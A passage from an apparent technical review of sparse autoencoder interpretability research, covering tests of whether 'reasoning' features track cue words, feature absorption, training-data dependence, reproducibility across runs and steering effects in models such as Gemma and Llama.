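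The average *d* of these candidates ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the 14 main runs, each with one model, one layer and one collection. These are medium to large effects by the usual conventions, but the two groups still overlap a lot. When Ma and colleagues instead ranked the features of one Gemma 3 4B layer by AUC, the top 100 had an average AUC of only 0.67. Many candidates were therefore weak detectors of reasoning even before adversarial testing.

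The two collections also produced different candidates. At the six Gemma 3 layers studied, the top 100 features from the mathematics solutions and the top 100 from General Inquiry had between 11 and 32 in common. A feature for reasoning in general should rank high on both lists, but ranking high on both does not show that a feature represents reasoning. The shared features that Ma and colleagues examined seemed to track mathematical notation, formal phrasing and remarks about one's own thinking.

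### Putting the cue into ordinary text

The next test, token injection, checks whether a few words are enough to activate a feature. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning passages. They then inserted three of the top ten into passages from the Pile, at the front, scattered through the text or in place of other words. Other versions of the test inserted short phrases, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them. Each of the eight versions compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones. They classified each feature by the version that had the largest effect on it.

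| Class | Rise in activation (*d*) | Candidates in the 14 main runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 614 (44%) |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 364 (26%) |

Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of candidates activated after injection in the main runs, counting every rise of at least 0.2. Eight further runs, six on other models and two with other ways of ranking the features, widen the range to 43–96%. The next table shows, for each model, the share of candidates with a large rise (*d* of at least 0.8), then the share with any counted rise.

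| Model | Layer | Mathematics solutions | General Inquiry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 | 54% / 79% | 47% / 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 23% / 45% | 33% / 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 | 38% / 75% | 29% / 64% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 58% / 90% | 46% / 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22 | 63% / 90% | 47% / 78% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27 | 66% / 89% | 39% / 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 46% / 77% | 25% / 59% |
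| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 37% / 83% | 26% / 67% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 8% / 46% | 6% / 43% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 2% / 56% | 1% / 43% |

With 500 passages in each group, *d* has a standard error of about 0.06, so chance would rarely produce a rise of 0.2, even in the best of eight attempts. But a rise of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation, and a feature could show it without activating on most of the altered passages. Large rises are better evidence that a feature detects words. The share of candidates with large rises ranges from two thirds in one Gemma 3 4B layer to almost none in Gemma 2.

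For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, on the mathematics solutions, the apparent effect of injection depends on whether one takes the mean or the median of the raw activations. The mean over all candidate features was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after injecting three words and 558 on reasoning, so by that measure injection closed almost all of the gap. But a few features with huge activations dominate the mean. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by the median injection closed only about a third of the gap.

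In the same run, putting the tokens at the front worked best for 70% of the features. But three loose words also make the opening ungrammatical, which could itself activate some features. A control with three unrelated words in the same place would isolate the effect of the cue.

The classification is reproducible. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, reran the procedure on the DeepSeek model and counted 46, 12, 21 and 21 features in the four classes, ordered from token-driven to context-dependent. The original counts were 46, 12, 19 and 23.

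### Texts written to fool a feature

A context-dependent feature could still respond to a style that three words don't reproduce. Ma and colleagues therefore asked Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, to find counterexamples. They call this LLM-guided falsification, and it went as follows:

1. Gemini read the passages and tokens that activated the feature most and proposed a pattern that might explain them.
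2. It wrote five texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording.
3. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if its activation exceeded half the maximum on the original reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted if its activation fell below 5% of that maximum.
4. The search stopped after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds, and Gemini then classified the feature as genuine or as a confound.

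One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired on a passage about sharing 17 candies between two children and on a text about setting an alarm clock, in which the narrator says what they need to determine and should check. It didn't fire on a paraphrase of the candy passage that still divided 17 by 2 and found the remainder but dropped the first-person planning. According to Gemini's analysis, the feature detects someone narrating their next steps. Another feature responded to "First, I need to", including in a text about coring an apple. A third responded mainly to words such as "separately" and "individually" and fired on advice about packing china.

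Gemini classified none of the 248 features examined in the main runs as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also classified none of the 126 features in the other runs as one. Ma and colleagues therefore found no candidate that met all three criteria in any of the 22 runs, although they examined at most 20 context-dependent features per run.

### Could any feature have passed?

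A score of 0 out of 374 could mean either that none of these features tracks reasoning or that the search would reject any detector. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind and needed only three of each that the feature got wrong. If a feature responded correctly to 90% of each kind, and the texts were independent, the search would still reach its target about 79% of the time. The verdict alone therefore doesn't distinguish a good detector from a bad one.

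The speed of the searches is more informative. Ma and colleagues give figures for 153 features, and three quarters of those searches ended within two rounds, after at most ten texts of each kind. A feature with a 10% error rate would fail that fast less than 1% of the time, so most of the features must have been wrong about a large share of the texts. But these texts were designed to cause errors, so they don't show how often the features fail on ordinary text from people or models. Running the same search on a detector known to be good would show how much of the failure rate comes from the search.

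Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. In one text that supposedly contains no reasoning, the narrator is assembling a bookshelf and looks for pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom. This is a little reasoning, so a reasoning feature should arguably fire on it. In another case, a passage in which the writer planned how to discuss the ethics of AI became a flat statement that the main risks lie in data collection. The planning is gone, so a planning feature should not fire on the new version. The candy paraphrase is a clearer case because it keeps the calculation. Having readers who don't know the activations pick out the valid counterexamples would be safer than relying on the language model that wrote them.

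Wording may also be part of reasoning, and Ma and colleagues agree that the two are often coupled. If a model usually writes "wait" just before it rechecks a step, a feature for "wait" works well enough to find rechecking in that model's usual output. But it would miss rechecking in a model that reasons in terser prose, and it would fire on a story about someone waiting for a bus. Whether these errors matter depends on the use, but the label "rechecking a step" would be wrong either way.

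The criteria are also strict in rejecting features that respond partly to cues and partly to reasoning. Ma and colleagues say their results don't rule out such mixed features, or reasoning spread over many features. They tested only the features that ranked highest in a comparison of reasoning text with general text. A feature can rank highly in that comparison by responding to anything typical of worked solutions, including their vocabulary. Ranking features on pairs of passages with the same subject and cue words might produce better candidates.

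### Why sparsity might favour the cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect cue features. In their model, the activation vector for a reasoning text is

$$\mathbf{h} = a\mathbf{v}_1 + b\mathbf{g}$$

The direction **v**₁ represents the cue, which appears with the same strength *a* every time. The vector **g** represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as their phrasing and how they divide into steps. It has random entries along *k* − 1 other directions, all at right angles to each other and to **v**₁. Each entry is normally distributed with variance 1/(*k* − 1), so the expected squared length of **g**, or its expected energy, is 1 for any *k*. The varied part of **h** has an expected energy of *b*².

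The model assumes a perfect dictionary **W**, whose columns are exactly these *k* directions, and finds the code **z** (the activations) by sparse coding, which here minimises

$$\|\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{z}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

Because the directions are at right angles, each entry of **z** can be solved separately. If **h** has strength *x* along a direction, the best value is *x* moved towards zero by λ/2, or exactly zero if *x* is smaller than λ/2 in size. The cue loses λ/2 only once, while the varied part can lose up to λ/2 along each of its directions. The more directions the varied part occupies, the less strength it has in each. With enough directions, most of these strengths fall below λ/2 and the corresponding entries of **z** become zero.

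The typical size of an entry is *b*/√(*k* − 1), so the outcome depends on how λ/2 compares with it:

$$u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

The theorem states that the expected energy recovered from the varied part is at most

$$b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

With *a* = *b* = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue and the varied part start with equal energy, and the code keeps these shares:

| Directions for the varied part | *u* | Varied part, upper bound | Varied part, exact value | Cue |
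| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 48% | 15% | 81% |
| 400 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% | 81% |
| 900 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% | 81% |

The exact values come from an intermediate step of the proof and are well below the bound. The varied part drops out without any narrower feature taking it over, so this isn't feature absorption. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK, where a code with few active features can hold only a small fraction of something spread over many directions.

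The model leaves out most of what happens in a real autoencoder, which has to learn its dictionary, has overlapping directions, and estimates the code in a single step. The most consequential assumption is that the varied part uses all its directions at once, whereas sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that each input uses only a few. If the content of each argument occupied only 4 of the 900 directions, with a strength of 0.5 in each, its energy would still be 1. But each strength would shrink only to 0.4, and the code would keep 4 × 0.4² = 64% of the energy.

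The theorem therefore applies to reasoning only if reasoning has no sparse description in the available directions, which is an empirical question. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, which don't depend on it.

### Full stops in six languages

Changing the language removes the English cue words, so a feature that still activates can't depend on their spelling, though it may depend on a cue that every language shares. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, had five small models solve school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept the problems it solved correctly in all six languages and trained autoencoders on its written solutions.

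They then looked for the most consistently shared features in one layer of each of four models. A feature qualified if it was active in at least four languages at the last token before the model's formatted answer. Of the nine features they describe, six fired on punctuation at the end of the solution, such as the full stop after "29" in English, German and Chinese. One fired on the word that introduces the answer, such as "is", "ist" or "es". The other two marked the start of a step or a change of format.

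The full-stop features do well by the definition of consistency used so far, because they fire in several languages, on sentences that mean the same thing, and at the same point in the argument. A researcher who saw only the overlap between languages might label one of these features "mathematical reasoning", when "end of the answer" fits better.

The proportion of six in nine is weak evidence about shared features in general, because Bogdanov and Huang chose the features at the end of a solution. Features for subtraction or for comparing quantities are more likely to be active earlier. Another of their results, which doesn't depend on that choice, is that solutions in different languages shared around 90% of their active features in Gemma 3 4B, whether or not the solutions were to the same problem. Most of that overlap can't reflect the content of a particular problem. A test of shared reasoning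 therefore needs a baseline of solutions to different problems, just as Karne needed a baseline of unrelated sentences.

### How much of the text a feature reads

Token injection and paraphrasing both require new texts for every feature. Lin and colleagues propose a measure that needs none, called feature nonlocality, which captures how widely the tokens that influence a feature are spread. Let *z* be the feature's activation at position *T*, and let **x**ₜ be the vector that represents the token at position *t* when it enters the model. The influence of that token is

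$$J(t) = \left\|\frac{\partial z}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}\right\|_2^2$$

which is large if a slight change to the token's vector would change the activation a lot. Dividing each influence by the total gives shares that add up to 1. Nonlocality, *H*, is the entropy of these shares, calculated as in SAE-LAPE's comparison of languages but with logarithms to base 2, which gives a result in bits. It is 0 if one token has all the influence and 3 if eight tokens share it equally, and with 128 tokens, the usual length in the study, the maximum is 7. Lin and colleagues normally average *H* over the 32 strongest activations of a feature.

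In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the name Robert scored about 1 bit, equivalent to an even spread over two tokens. A feature labelled "conditional language and uncertainty expressions" scored 5.1 bits, equivalent to 34 tokens. Another feature in the same layer had almost the same label, "conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes", but scored 1.4 bits, equivalent to fewer than three tokens. It probably depends on a few words such as "might". The 5.1-bit feature is therefore a reasonable first choice for detecting uncertainty in medical notes, where those words may be missing.

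The measure agrees moderately with the injection test. Lin and colleagues drew pairs of candidate reasoning features from the DeepSeek model, one token-driven and one context-dependent. The context-dependent feature had the higher nonlocality in 73% to 84% of pairs, depending on the layer and the autoencoder. But at layer 19 the two classes averaged 4.4 and 4.7 bits, or about 21 and 26 tokens, so a feature's value alone isn't enough to classify it.

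The agreement with paraphrasing was weaker. For each feature, Lin and colleagues measured how much of its activation remained after a paraphrase and subtracted how much remained after they shuffled the words. This gives a graded score instead of a pass or fail, which avoids some of the trouble with searching for counterexamples. The score's rank correlation with nonlocality was 0.27 over 96 features.

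Nonlocality can also vary with the domain. Lin and colleagues ranked 2,000 features by nonlocality on Wikipedia text, mathematics problems and Python code. In Gemma 2 2B, correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.71 to 0.92. In Llama 3 8B, the average correlation was between 0.40 and 0.61, depending on the layer, and measurement noise only partly explains why it was not higher. Some features in that model may rely on a word or two in one kind of text and on a longer passage in another.

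A low nonlocality value is good evidence against an ambitious label, since a feature that depends on two tokens is unlikely to track an argument. It isn't proof, because the measure covers only slight changes to the text and can miss a word that matters only when it is removed. A high value shows that a feature depends on many tokens, but not what information it uses from them. A feature for first-person planning prose would also have to depend on many tokens. Lin and colleagues found higher nonlocality in context-dependent features, but when Ma and colleagues had Gemini examine 40 such features from the DeepSeek model, it classified all of them as confounds.

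The nonlocality measure was most decisive where the cue was a position in the text. CC-Delta, a published method for defending models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), selects the features whose activations differ most between harmful requests and the same requests inside a disguising wrapper. Lin and colleagues reproduced the selection and found that 21 of the 25 features had a nonlocality of exactly zero. These features fired almost only on the first token of the undisguised request, where no earlier text could influence them. The wrapper moved the request away from the start of the prompt, so the comparison mostly picked out features that mark where a text begins.

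## How much depends on the way the autoencoder was trained?

Each feature in the tests so far came from a single trained autoencoder, so its failures may come from that autoencoder rather than the language model. When the living-room feature did not activate on French text, the model may still have represented living rooms, and a different feature may have captured that information. The number of features, the training text and the random starting values all affect how an autoencoder divides a model's activity into features.

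### Splitting and absorption

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a feature can fail to capture all of the concept it seems to represent. In feature splitting, a single "mathematics" feature breaks up into separate features for algebra, geometry and other branches. In feature absorption, a feature for words that start with S fails to fire on "short" or "small" because the features for those words already encode the first letter.

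Suppose a researcher searches for a mathematics feature using algebra exercises. An algebra feature will look ideal but won't activate on geometry. A more precise label solves that case, but a concept can also be split between features in ways that nobody would think to put in a label. For example, one feature might respond to uncertainty in ordinary prose and another to uncertainty in clinical shorthand, which could explain why the hypothetical uncertainty feature missed most of the medical notes.

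Absorption creates exceptions that no natural label describes. The feature in the example fires on words that start with S, except *short* and *small*. These exceptions are the same in every domain, but the two words are more common in some domains than in others. If they make up 1% of the S-words in court judgments and 30% of those in clothing reviews, the feature's sensitivity is 99% in the first domain and 70% in the second. The feature then seems to behave differently in the two domains, even though only the frequency of the two words differs.

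In both cases the model's activation vector still contains the concept. A quick first check is to see which other features fire on the texts that the feature missed. If the same narrower feature fires on many of them, splitting or absorption is a likely cause. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work that found absorption in hundreds of autoencoders, and absorption may account for part of the drop in sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured in wider autoencoders.

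### Why sparsity rewards the holes

A small example shows why training produces absorption. Suppose the token "short" carries the general property "starts with S" at a strength of 3 and its own meaning at a strength of 4, along two directions at right angles. Two clean features would fire at 3 and 4. A single merged feature, pointing along the sum of the two, reconstructs exactly the same vector with one activation of

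$$\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$$

The total activation falls from 7 to 5, and the number of active features falls from two to one. A penalty on total activation and a TopK limit therefore both favour the merged feature, and the general feature stops activating on "short".

Jin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the merged feature reconstructs the vector equally well every time, which holds only if the ratio of the two strengths stays constant. That is plausible for a single word, but for a broad subject whose strength varies from text to text, merging would make the reconstruction somewhat less accurate, so the incentive to merge should be weaker.

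The usual penalties treat each token separately. C2R (cross-sample consistency regularisation) adds a penalty on each feature's activations over a whole batch of tokens. Let **Z**ᵢ be the list of feature *i*'s activations in the batch, and let *j*(*i*) be the feature whose decoder direction is most similar to its own. With *ρ*ᵢ as the cosine similarity of those two directions (or zero if it is negative) and *M* as the number of features, the penalty is

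$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \rho_i^2 \left(\|\mathbf{Z}_i\|_2 + \|\mathbf{Z}_{j(i)}\|_2\right)$$

In a batch of ten tokens that all start with S at a strength of 3, one of which is "short", the two lists for clean features have lengths of √90 ≈ 9.5 and 4, which add up to 13.5. With absorption, the lengths are √81 = 9 and 5, which add up to 14, so the clean features now have the advantage. The weight *ρ*² increases that advantage because clean features are at right angles, which makes their term zero. The merged feature has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the general one, so that pair's term is 0.36 × 14, or about 5.

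The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over five training runs with 65,536 features. BatchTopK, the baseline, is a variant of TopK that shares its limit on active features across a batch. OrtSAE penalises similar decoder directions, and Matryoshka autoencoders train each of several nested subsets of features to reconstruct the activations on its own.

| Autoencoder | Absorption | Average similarity to nearest feature | Preservation of the model's predictions |
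| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.10 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK with C2R | 0.066 | 0.10 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.19 | 0.960 |

C2R cut absorption by about two thirds without harming reconstruction. But OrtSAE achieved most of the same reduction, and their margins of error (about 0.02 each) overlap. Pushing the directions apart may therefore account for most of C2R's reduction. Matryoshka autoencoders had the least absorption of all. Jin and colleagues prefer C2R because it preserves the model's predictions better, though that difference is small. Splitting barely changed: the average concept needed 1.10 features before and 1.04 after.

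The absorption measure covers cases where a feature tied to a particular token stops a more general one from activating. The drop from 0.191 to 0.066 therefore suggests better consistency, but it doesn't show that features are more sensitive on medical notes or Russian text.

### What was in the training text

An autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature for something that rarely occurs in its training text. In an early comparison of domains, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained separate autoencoders on the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers. The input was one vector per abstract from an OpenAI embedding model, so the features describe whole abstracts rather than a language model's activity on each token.

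A language model labelled each feature using the five abstracts that activated it most strongly and some that didn't activate it. A second model then used the label to predict whether the feature would fire on six other abstracts. The median correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.85 to 0.98 in astronomy, depending on the size of the autoencoder, and 0.65 to 0.71 in computer science. So the same method can produce much better labels in one field than in another. The reason is unclear, because the two collections differ in size as well as subject, and astronomers may write about things that are easier to name. O'Neill and colleagues tested each set of labels only within its own field, so the figures don't measure how a feature behaves in a new field.

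Kissane and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of training text more cleanly in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, with identical settings and 400 million tokens each. One used text from the Pile, and the other used chatbot conversations from LmSys-Chat-1M.

They tested the concept of a request that the model should refuse. They averaged the model's activation vectors at the end of harmful instructions and subtracted the average for harmless ones, which gives a "refusal direction". Then they measured how many features it took to rebuild that direction. A single feature from the chat-trained autoencoder rebuilt it better than 32 features from the one trained on the Pile.

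The labels differed as well. Two of the three most important features in the chat-trained autoencoder fired at the end of harmful requests, and the third fired at the end of harmless ones. In the other autoencoder, the top feature often fired at the end of the chatbot's answers, and the second fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The feature in that autoencoder that best matched the refusal direction seemed to respond to harm in general and fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Someone who saw it fire on harmful requests might label it a harmful-request feature, but it would probably also fire on a news report about a bombing.

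One autoencoder had a fairly clean feature for harmful requests and the other had nothing close, but the standard measures differed little between them. On chat text, the Pile autoencoder explained 75% of the variance in the activations, compared with 81% for the chat autoencoder. On text from the Pile, the figures were roughly reversed.

Kissane and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the base version of the model, which had no chat training. The base model's autoencoder trained on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction more accurately than the chat model's autoencoder trained on the Pile, so the training text mattered more than the model version. These results come from one very small model, with one autoencoder for each combination of model version and training text, and the researchers call them preliminary. More specialised text isn't necessarily better. In the discussion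 under *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, one participant guessed that very narrow training data would increase splitting, because an autoencoder with few concepts to learn could use its spare features for niche combinations.

### Adding features for a new domain

Retraining an autoencoder for every domain is expensive, and it can destroy what the autoencoder already does well. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, leave the original untouched and train a second, much smaller one on its mistakes. If **x** is an activation vector and **x̂** is the original reconstruction, the second autoencoder reads **x** and learns to predict the error:

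$$\hat{\mathbf{e}} \approx \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

The final reconstruction is **x̂** + **ê**. The researchers added 1,024 features for each domain and trained them on a billion tokens. The table shows the share of variance explained before and after adding these features.

| Domain | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 57% → 72% | 55% → 70% |
| Russian text | 46% → 73% | 66% → 71% |
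| United Nations debates | 69% → 77% | 67% → 76% |

On general text, the reconstruction measures changed by less than 1%. Retraining the whole Qwen autoencoder on the debates raised its score on them to 85%, but lowered its score on general text from 72% to 52%. Adding 1,024 randomly initialised features to the original dictionary and training only those worked almost as well as boosting, with slightly more active features per token.

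Koriagin and colleagues trained the Qwen autoencoder on educational web pages, and it explained less than half of the variance on Russian text. Some features may therefore look inconsistent between English and Russian because the autoencoder represents Russian poorly in general. Reporting explained variance for each domain alongside each feature's sensitivity would help identify such cases.

However, boosting does not make an existing feature more consistent. The original autoencoder stays frozen, so a "diseases" feature that does not activate on Russian text still will not. The new part may learn a separate feature for diseases in Russian, which would split the concept by language. Someone who relies only on the original feature would still miss diseases in Russian text, and the higher explained variance could make them overconfident.

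### Training on longer stretches of text

A different remedy changes what each set of activations describes. *Beyond Token Scale* starts from the observation that an autoencoder trained to reconstruct single tokens has to spend many of its features on wording and formatting. The paper instead averages the model's activation vectors over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\mathbf{x}_t$$

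A Mean-Chunk autoencoder reconstructs this average. A Cross-Chunk autoencoder receives the average for one chunk and predicts the average for a neighbouring chunk of the same document. The language model processes the two chunks separately. The particular words of the first chunk often help little with this prediction, but its subject usually carries over to the neighbouring chunk.

The experiments used Qwen3.5 9B, and each autoencoder had 65,536 features and was trained on a billion tokens. To measure how many features stand for something more than wording, the researchers sampled 1,000 features from each autoencoder and looked at ten passages, all from different documents, that strongly activated each feature. A feature passed if at least six of the passages shared a stable meaning or function and no simple surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain them. In the Mean-Chunk autoencoder,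 34.8% of the sampled features passed, compared with 17.2% in a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on single tokens.

They also ran a version of the cue-word test on backtracking, in which a writer gives up one plan and tries another. After they removed words such as "wait" but kept the change of plan, the chosen Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the passages, compared with less than 5% for the features chosen from two token-level autoencoders. This is the most encouraging evidence so far that the kind of feature Ma and colleagues looked for and didn't find may exist, although it concerns only one feature for one kind of reasoning.

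The Cross-Chunk autoencoder did best at finding a passage from the same document among other candidates when the two passages shared few words. The right passage was in its top five 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the best token-level autoencoder. But neighbouring chunks usually share a style and format as well as a subject, so the features may track any of these. Because averaging dilutes single sentences, a chunk feature is better suited to identifying a passage's subject than to catching one deceptive remark.

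### Do two training runs find the same features?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They then paired the features one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder and once using the decoder. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

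Separate training runs of the same autoencoder shared only 30% of their features for Llama 3 8B (131,000 features) and 42% for Pythia-160M (about 33,000 features). Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any other run. Agreement between runs was lower for wider autoencoders and rose with longer training. It was higher for autoencoders that used ReLU with a penalty on total activation than for those that used TopK.

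Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. Their score, PW-MCC (pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient), also pairs the features of two runs, but averages the similarity over all pairs. TopK autoencoders reached about 0.80 with suitable architecture choices.

The two numbers conflict less than they seem to, because one is the share of features above a similarity threshold and the other is an average similarity. If a third of the pairs were identical and the rest had a similarity just below 0.7, the average would be almost 0.80, but only a third of the features would count as shared. An average of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of features recur. This doesn't fully reconcile the two results, which also differ in models, sizes and settings.

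The features seem to depend more on the training text than on the random starting values. In an informal comparison on GPT-2 small, about 55% of features had a match after a change of random seed, 43% to 60% after a change of activation function, and only 6% to 29% after a change of dataset. The lowest values involved a collection of simple children's stories, an unusually narrow corpus, but even between two broad web collections only 29% of features had a match.

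Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that some of this instability comes from training on text unlike what the model would write. They gave each model only the marker that starts an input, let it generate about 100 million tokens, and trained autoencoders on that text. For Pythia 2.8B, two runs on the generated text shared 29% of their features, compared with 13% to 22% for runs on three instruction datasets. For Pythia 1.4B, the advantage over the best instruction dataset disappeared (71.5% against 71.4%).

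Training on ordinary web text worked about as well as training on the model's own writing, and usually slightly better. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shared portion was 9% with the model's own text and 9% to 11% with two web collections. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is already familiar to these models, and that a larger generated sample might cover more of what a model can do. The experiment is some evidence against training on unfamiliar material, but not a reason to replace a good web corpus.

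### How much text reproducible features need

The low figures may partly reflect short training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same strict definition of a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

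| Training tokens | BatchTopK features shared with the reference | ReLU features shared with the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens. Scores for how well labels predict firing did not improve steadily with more data and were sometimes higher with less. A researcher who checked only these measures could stop training long before the individual features had settled.

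Agreement was much higher on a weaker test: at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK features. But partners can have different meanings. In one ReLU pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the short run responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both features responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

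Even the strict figures may overstate how well the runs agree. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same index number in both autoencoders. Since the numbering is arbitrary, this suggests that the runs began from the same random starting values. Runs with independent starting values would probably agree less.

### Why agreement doesn't settle what a feature detects

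A feature that recurs across training runs is not an accident of one run's starting values, but it can still fail in the same domain every time. Absorption is one reason, because the incentive for it is present in every run. Two autoencoders can both learn a feature for words starting with S that doesn't fire on "short". The two features would match almost perfectly and fail on the same clothing reviews.

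If a feature has no counterpart in another training run, that is only weak evidence that it is unreliable. One of the unshared features that Paulo and Belrose examined fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given that label could predict well when the feature fired, with a detection score of 0.87 out of 1. The nearest feature in the other run had a vague label about characters inside longer words. The first feature may still be reliable on legal text, and the second run may simply have divided the model's activity differently.

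Repeated runs are more useful when researchers also test the features on different domains. Heindrich and colleagues looked for an answerability feature in one autoencoder per layer, so another run might have contained one that transferred better. Repeated runs can also help explain why a "deception" feature misses text in Serbian Cyrillic. If its counterparts in five separately trained autoencoders all miss the same sentences, the cause is probably the language model or something the runs share, such as their training text. If only one misses them, the auditor can use another.

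## Does consistent firing show what the model does with a feature?

A feature could fire on deceptive text in every language and format without influencing whether the model deceives anyone. Probes, paraphrase tests and comparisons between training runs show only when a feature fires, however many domains they cover, because they leave its activation as it is. To learn what the model does with the feature, researchers have to change the activation and see how the output changes.

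### What a feature detects and what it adds

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as the detecting part of an autoencoder and the decoder as the generating part. No firing test would distinguish two features that fire on exactly the same texts but push the output in opposite directions.

Steering sets a feature's activation higher or lower than it would naturally be, which shows what the feature can do. Ablation sets it to zero, which shows what the feature was contributing. For a text *c*, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* defines the effect of ablating feature *j* as

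$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi_c\big(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j\big) - \phi_c(\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

Here *φ*ᶜ runs the rest of the model and returns its logits, the scores for every possible next token. Both terms start from the reconstruction **x̂**, so the autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't count as an effect of the feature. Ablation always removes the same direction, **d**ⱼ, but the change in the logits can differ between texts because later layers combine that direction with information from the rest of the text.

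A feature often promotes something different from what it detects. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would promote most if it acted directly on the output. Their input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. Their output score measures how much more likely the list's top token becomes when they amplify the feature after the words "In my experience,".

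Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third tended to show the reverse. One early feature fired on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it only made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A later feature made the model write about a girl's messy hair. Its input score was 0 because none of its top-activating tokens was on its list of hair words, so a search for features that fire on "hair" could easily have missed it.

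Selecting features by output score also improved steering. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered features with lower scores that other researchers had published.

### Comparing the two ends of 215 features

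Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that describes both ends of a feature and the connection between them. It runs on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and works as follows:

1. It collects text that activates the feature and proposes a description. It then writes prompts that should activate the feature and closely related ones that shouldn't. The description passes if the feature behaves as predicted on at least 80% of each kind.
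2. It changes the feature's activation in texts where the feature already fires, and records the tokens whose logits rise and fall most. It describes what the feature promotes, and loses points if the description also covers tokens that the feature suppresses.
3. It writes an explanation of how the two descriptions are connected, which DeepSeek rates from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 passes.

The agent revises whatever fails, for up to ten rounds. Liu and colleagues ran it on 250 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, and 215 passed the first two tests. They sorted those 215 features by how the two ends were related.

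| Relation | Features | Fires on | Promotes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalent: the same concept | 63 (29.3%) | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Shift: different concepts with a supported link | 137 (63.7%) | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Break: no supported link | 15 (7.0%) | "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" |

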